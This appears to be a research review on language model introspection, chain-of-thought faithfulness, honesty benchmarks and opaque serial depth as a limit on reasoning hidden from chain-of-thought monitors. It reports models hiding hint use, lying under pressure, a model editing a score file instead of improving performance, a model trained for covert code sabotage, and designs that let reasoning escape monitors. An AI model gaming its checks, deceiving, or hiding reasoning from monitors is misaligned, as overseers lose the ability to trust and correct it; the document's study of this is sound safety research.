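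- Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the vectors of one sentence out of nine and asked which one it was.

| Experiment | Model | Task | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Notice and name the concept | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Notice an injection | 53.9% (best layer) | 0 in 30 |
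| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Name the concept | 13.9% (best layer) | – |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Notice an injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Notice an earlier injection | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, after a text on how models could do this | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Notice an earlier injection | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B | Pick the altered sentence | 89.6% | (chance: 11.1%) |

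Noticing that something is odd takes less self-knowledge than describing it. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Injection also produced plainly false claims. At one setting, in 29% of its coherent answers, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of reporting real injections at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the models detect something.

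Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models specifically detect interventions on their internal states. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain this. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal vectors, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

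*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defends the stronger reading. It applies Lindsey's four conditions to a task in which researchers alter a model's internal vectors but leave the visible text unchanged. The task addresses two of the conditions by testing whether the report depends on the internal state and ruling out influence through the text. The paper measures accuracy separately. For the fourth condition, it relies on evidence that the model processes information about its state, and regulates whether to express it, before it answers. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "introspection" should require. The weaker ability isn't enough for a user who wants to know how a model reached an answer, because "something unusual happened" doesn't explain the answer.

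### Information that training leaves unreported

Several of these failures clearly come from training. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the model's vectors. Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the same architecture answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The information had been available from early on, and the model had to learn to report it. (Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, so success at this task needn't imply broad access to one's own computation.)

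Later training can also suppress a report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's vectors that drives refusals, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this hides injections they could otherwise report. Adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found related evidence in Qwen, where the signal for "yes" under injection was strong around layer 60 of 64 and faded just before the output. But the text that helped Qwen reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

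A model can easily report only some of what is inside it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word, the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to write that word later. When Claude had silently chosen a sport, replacing the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it report rugby, so the report does draw on these patterns. But they account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and according to the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they carry coherent content only in a middle band of layers.

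In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so the process that wrote the text didn't use the pattern behind the report. An explanation based on patterns the model can report could therefore be honest and still misdescribe how the model produced its text.

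### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

A chain of thought can be part of a computation and also look like a description of it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists tests of whether the answer depends on the written steps. Researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the steps, reword them, or replace them with filler. If the answer survives without the steps, the model may not have needed them. That doesn't make the steps false, since a model that can add two numbers in one pass may also write out the same addition correctly. (How much reasoning can stay unwritten is the subject of *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026).)

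Hints give a more direct test of truthfulness. Researchers add a suggested answer to a question, and if the model switches to it, they check whether its reasoning mentions the suggestion. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises two sets of results. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young found in 2026 that rates across 12 open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that training method predicted the rate better than size did. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison, limited to one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases where the reasoning mentions a hint but the final answer omits it.

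A transformer can easily report that its prompt hints at answer C, because the hint is in the input and every layer can read it at every later token. Determining whether the hint changed the answer is harder, because the model would have to work out what it would have answered without it. A model that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be unable to detect its effect, rather than dishonest. People have the same difficulty. In experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes.

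Models can learn to explain themselves better. In one task, Li, Guo and colleagues had models predict how a model's answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. Here too, models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them. Ordinary explanations also carry some information about a model's behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behavior better from its own explanation than from one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This was true even for the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning, so the advantage can't come only from access to written reasoning.

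### Saying what one doesn't believe

A false explanation isn't a lie if the model represents it as true, and a true statement can be dishonest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who suspects that the linesmen have taken bribes. If the referee repeats the linesmen's call without believing it and the call happens to be right, the report is true but dishonest.

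To test honesty, researchers therefore need evidence of a model's belief that is separate from the statement they are testing. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) first elicits the belief and then uses a prompt that pressures the model to say something else. For example, a model might state in a neutral conversation that a product failed its safety test, then deny it when asked to speak for the manufacturer. The denial counts as dishonest even if the original belief was wrong. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the same method on more models and scored honesty separately from accuracy.

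Models trained with more computation were less honest on Ren and colleagues' main measure, partly because larger models have beliefs about more of the questions and so have more chances to contradict themselves. When the researchers excluded questions on which a model had no belief, the relationship weakened, and on a second measure it disappeared.

A limit on expressivity can't explain these lies. The model has already produced the true statement (or what it treats as true) in a neutral conversation, and repeating it takes only a few tokens. Some setting of the weights would give the same answer under pressure, because the model would only have to ignore the pressure. Training that rewards models for doing what a prompt asks is a more likely cause. Some of these statements may be closer to acting than to lying, but a limit on expressivity wouldn't explain that either.

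A model's actions can also provide evidence of its beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), researchers ask a model for the probability that a condition is present and also have it choose an action. Suppose the model gives 100 patients the same 30% probability of having a disease but recommends treatment for only some of them. If the disease is more common among the patients it would treat, its choices contain information that the stated probability leaves out. The paper concludes that a rational agent in this position must "know more than they say". In a language model, however, the process that produces the probability may be unable to use some of the information available to the process that chooses the action.

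A model's reports can draw on the patterns that Anthropic studied. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values. This doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive, since "manipulation" can also mean handling data. The evidence is stronger for a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output could look unremarkable, the patterns for "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" were active at the start of its response, but they weren't active in an unmodified model. The model could have put this content into words, so its training explains why it didn't report it, rather than a limit on depth or access.

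### Training a model to admit faults

If training causes the silence, different training should be able to change it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests counterfactual reflection training, which teaches a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupts a task and asks it to reflect. The model also behaved better when no one interrupted the task, although the researchers hadn't trained that behavior. Patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active during the uninterrupted task, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This shows that training what a model would say about its conduct can change the conduct. It doesn't show that the model's reports about its own faults became more accurate.

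Rewarding such reports raises the same problem as rewarding "I don't know". Suppose a model earns 1 point for a task that looks successful, 0 if a grader notices a hidden fault, and r points for admitting a fault. If the grader notices hidden faults with probability q, hiding one earns 1 − q on average, so admitting it earns more only if r is greater than 1 − q. If the grader notices 30% of hidden faults, an admission has to earn more than 0.7 points, which leaves little incentive to avoid the fault.

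A developer can avoid this trade-off by scoring the task first and then rewarding the report only for accuracy, so that an admission can't lower the task score. Someone still has to check whether the report is accurate. This is easiest when a fault leaves evidence outside the model, such as an edited score file, and hardest when the report is about which of several considerations decided an answer.

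## Do the limits force hard reasoning into the open?

If people can't rely on a model's account of how it reached an answer, they might still be able to read the reasoning itself, if the model had to write it down. A transformer's limited depth is a reason to think it sometimes must. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through a written token, so a calculation with more dependent steps than the layers can carry out has to pass through text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) relied on this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* when they urged developers to monitor chains of thought. They also warned that a change in model design could remove this opportunity.

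Under this argument, a model can still do plenty of silent work. A model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 1,000 forward passes, and each can compute things that never appear in the text. Attention carries the results to later tokens, but only upwards through the layers, so no silent chain of steps can be longer than the stack of layers.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Layers are a poor unit for measuring such a chain, because nobody has settled what counts as a layer in a new design, and an attention layer does more in sequence than a simple multiplication. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind count gates instead. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, they turn the network into a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one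 number. The depth of a network that computes a function f is then

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f (max length of a path through C)

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights. Without that condition, an enormous table of stored answers could make a deep computation look shallow.

Next, they mark the points in the computation that people can read. For an ordinary language model, these are the prompt, the answer and every token of the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

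Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 levels of gates.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1 level), adds the four products in pairs (2 levels) and replaces a negative total with zero (1 level), which makes 4.
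- The output unit multiplies four inputs (1 level) and adds the products (2 levels), which makes 3.

The total is 9. This is an upper bound, since someone might find a shallower circuit for the same function.

The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
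| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 62 layers, so each layer accounts for almost 190 levels. Many of these levels only add up long lists of numbers in pairs, so the 11,662 levels amount to far fewer steps of an argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds in seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many feed-forward blocks for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers infer that mixtures of experts are probably shallower. The comparison is loose because their mixture model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48 and its bound was for a text of only 512 tokens.

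### How depth grows with the design

For other designs, the paper gives growth rates. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of entries in each vector, and N is the number of latent steps. The values in the last column are for 80 layers, 8,192 entries, 131,072 tokens and 1,000 latent steps, with every constant set to 1.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most like | Example |
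|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) | 2,400 |
| Recurrent network, which carries a vector from each token to the next | (L + T) log D | 1.7 million |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | L·N·(log T + log D) | 2.4 million |

In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final vector back into the bottom layer after each pass instead of using it to pick a token. This lets it take many steps without writing anything.

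If a model keeps a store of vectors between conversations, its depth has no bound in terms of L, T and D, because each stored item can build on earlier ones. Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise them repeatedly. If the intermediate drafts count as readable, the depth of these models is no greater than that of a single revision.

### What counts as readable

Every number above depends on that "if". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use the text alone to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what training rewarded the text for. They acknowledge that neither approach gives a clean definition.

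Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a fixed standard. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions:

1. Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Virtually all the possible outputs got their meaning from that pretraining.
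3. Nobody has altered the model to treat those outputs as a different type of data.

Ordinary later training doesn't change a model's depth, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a developer can work out the depth of a planned model before training it. The drawback is that a low depth doesn't guarantee legible reasoning.

They also allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so their figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma above. For an ordinary transformer that reads S tokens with vectors of d entries, they estimate

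depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, 12,288 entries and a window of 2,048 tokens, this gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Doubling the width would raise it to 8,448, and a window of 256,000 tokens would raise it to 8,736. Only extra layers add much.

The depth between tokens has grown slowly while models have become far more capable, because developers have lengthened serial computations by letting models write more, which leaves that depth unchanged. Among open models that write a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

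### Designs that lengthen the silent chain

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of repetitions. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once, but a developer can add repetitions much more easily than layers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth this way would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

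Mamba and DeltaNet models are less deep than they look. They carry a hidden vector from token to token, but a parallel circuit can compute the same result with only modest extra depth. That extra depth makes the open model Kimi-K3, which uses a version of DeltaNet, deeper per layer than a standard transformer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but the researchers attribute this to a flaw in their definition, which counts long sequences of trivial operations as depth.

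Latent reasoning increases depth much more. COCONUT, a method from Meta, uses the kind of latent chain described above, so 1,000 latent steps make it 1,000 times as deep as one pass. Several other designs have a similar effect:

- Abstract chain of thought gives the model new tokens that never had a meaning in human language.
- Soft tokens feed back a blend of many tokens' vectors in place of a single chosen token.
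- Full-bandwidth transformers pass vectors from step to step alongside the text.
- Some diffusion models revise vectors as well as words, or in place of them.
- Test-time training changes the model's weights many times while it works on one answer.

Sheffield and colleagues admit that the last case is debatable. A weight update can carry information from the top of the network to the bottom, but a model may never learn to use it for reasoning.

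A looped model can also become deep through its cache, the store of keys and values that later tokens read. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a looped model that runs ten repetitions per token but has cache space for only five. The sixth repetition overwrites what the first one stored, so the next token's first repetition reads a result from the previous token's sixth. Each token extends the chain of silent computation by about five repetitions, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 5,000 repetitions long, although no single token gets more than ten.

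### The depth of OpenAI's current models

These distinctions became the subject of a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and extend it. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

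The most specific reassurance, which others have widely repeated, came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wrote in a post on X, which MBaert quotes and links, that the "depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". TNW (2026), a technology news site, dates his response to the reports to Wednesday, 2 September.

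The statement compares Astra's depth to that of a model whose depth OpenAI has never published, and it doesn't define depth. Whether depth refers to one token or a whole answer makes almost no difference for an ordinary transformer, but as MBaert points out, it could make an enormous difference for a looped model with a shared cache. Nothing public shows that Astra shares its cache this way. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit the statement.

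### What models can do without writing

We can't tell from a bound on depth how much a model can do within it, so researchers have also measured that directly. In Sinha and colleagues' 2025 tests, models could add at most about six numbers without a chain of thought.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports far greater ability. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers gave Astra 37 sets of problems, told it to answer immediately, and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. On 31 of the sets, the whole answer was a single token. The table compares some of the scores with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

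| Problems, answered with no written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". The result on those problems supports his remark.

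GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, with a wide margin of error. Astra's is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long problems to show where it fails. A direct fit to the single-token sets gave 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. Earlier in 2026, the same group forecast that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

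A reader replied under the original post that the upper end of the range comes from the assumption, because Astra might well solve half of all problems that take people two to four hours. The objection is sound, so only the lower end, about 8 minutes, is reasonably secure. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary problems included.

The time a person needs to solve a problem is also a poor guide to its serial depth. A model may recognise a problem that takes a person half an hour, or solve it by trying many approaches in parallel. In the same tests, adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. These tokens add no serial steps, so some of Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning must come from parallel work.

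MBaert tried to isolate serial work with long lists of small calculations, such as "b = b − d", in which later lines use the results of earlier ones. The model had to answer with only the final value. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts, but in new versions designed to prevent shortcuts, Astra's lead over the other models was still about threefold.

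If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, the most likely explanation is that earlier models used only a small part of their depth. Their weakness would then be a problem of learnability, like many of the failures in earlier sections. Long lists don't necessarily require long chains either. One of the new versions uses only swaps, as in a shell game, so a model could shorten the chain by combining swaps in pairs. The results don't rule out a hidden recurrence in Astra, but they can be explained without one.

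Pachocki (2026) similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't reason in words, and lists this among the reasons OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought.

### What a bound on depth can rule out

Proving that a model can't do a task silently requires an upper bound on the model's depth and a lower bound on the depth the task needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues supply the upper bound, but nobody knows how to prove a useful lower bound for a realistic task, for the same reason that nobody can separate TC0 from NC1.

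Conjectures fill part of the gap. The DeepMind paper cites the problem of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If the usual conjectures hold, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve every case as the problem grows. But this result is asymptotic, and a particular plan may be small enough to compute in one pass. The clearest candidates for calculations that a model must write out are those that seem to allow no shortcut, such as applying a cryptographic hash function to its own output a million times, and few of the plans that worry safety researchers resemble these.

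A few thousand levels of gates are enough for many computations, including, with suitable weights, tracking any shell game that fits in a 256,000-token window. Many forms of dishonesty need far fewer levels. A model can leave a hint out of its explanation, or deny under pressure something it said earlier, without a long calculation. Limited depth therefore makes it hard for a model to hide a long chain of dependent reasoning, but does little to stop it from hiding a simple motive.

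Even when a calculation has to pass through text, the argument shows only that the tokens carry the information, not that their ordinary meaning does. The reason to expect ordinary meaning is that models learned to write from human text, but heavy training on other goals can weaken that link. In principle, a transformer could write text that carries information its readers can't detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no sign of this in Astra, though Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

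The practical evidence is more encouraging than the theory alone. In stress tests described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, researchers used tasks that models could do well only with a chain of thought, and the models struggled to keep what a monitor was looking for out of their written reasoning. But this protection covers only tasks that models can't do without writing out their reasoning. In 2025 models still needed written reasoning to add up seven numbers, but by September 2026 they could solve most of the competition mathematics problems in the tests without it.
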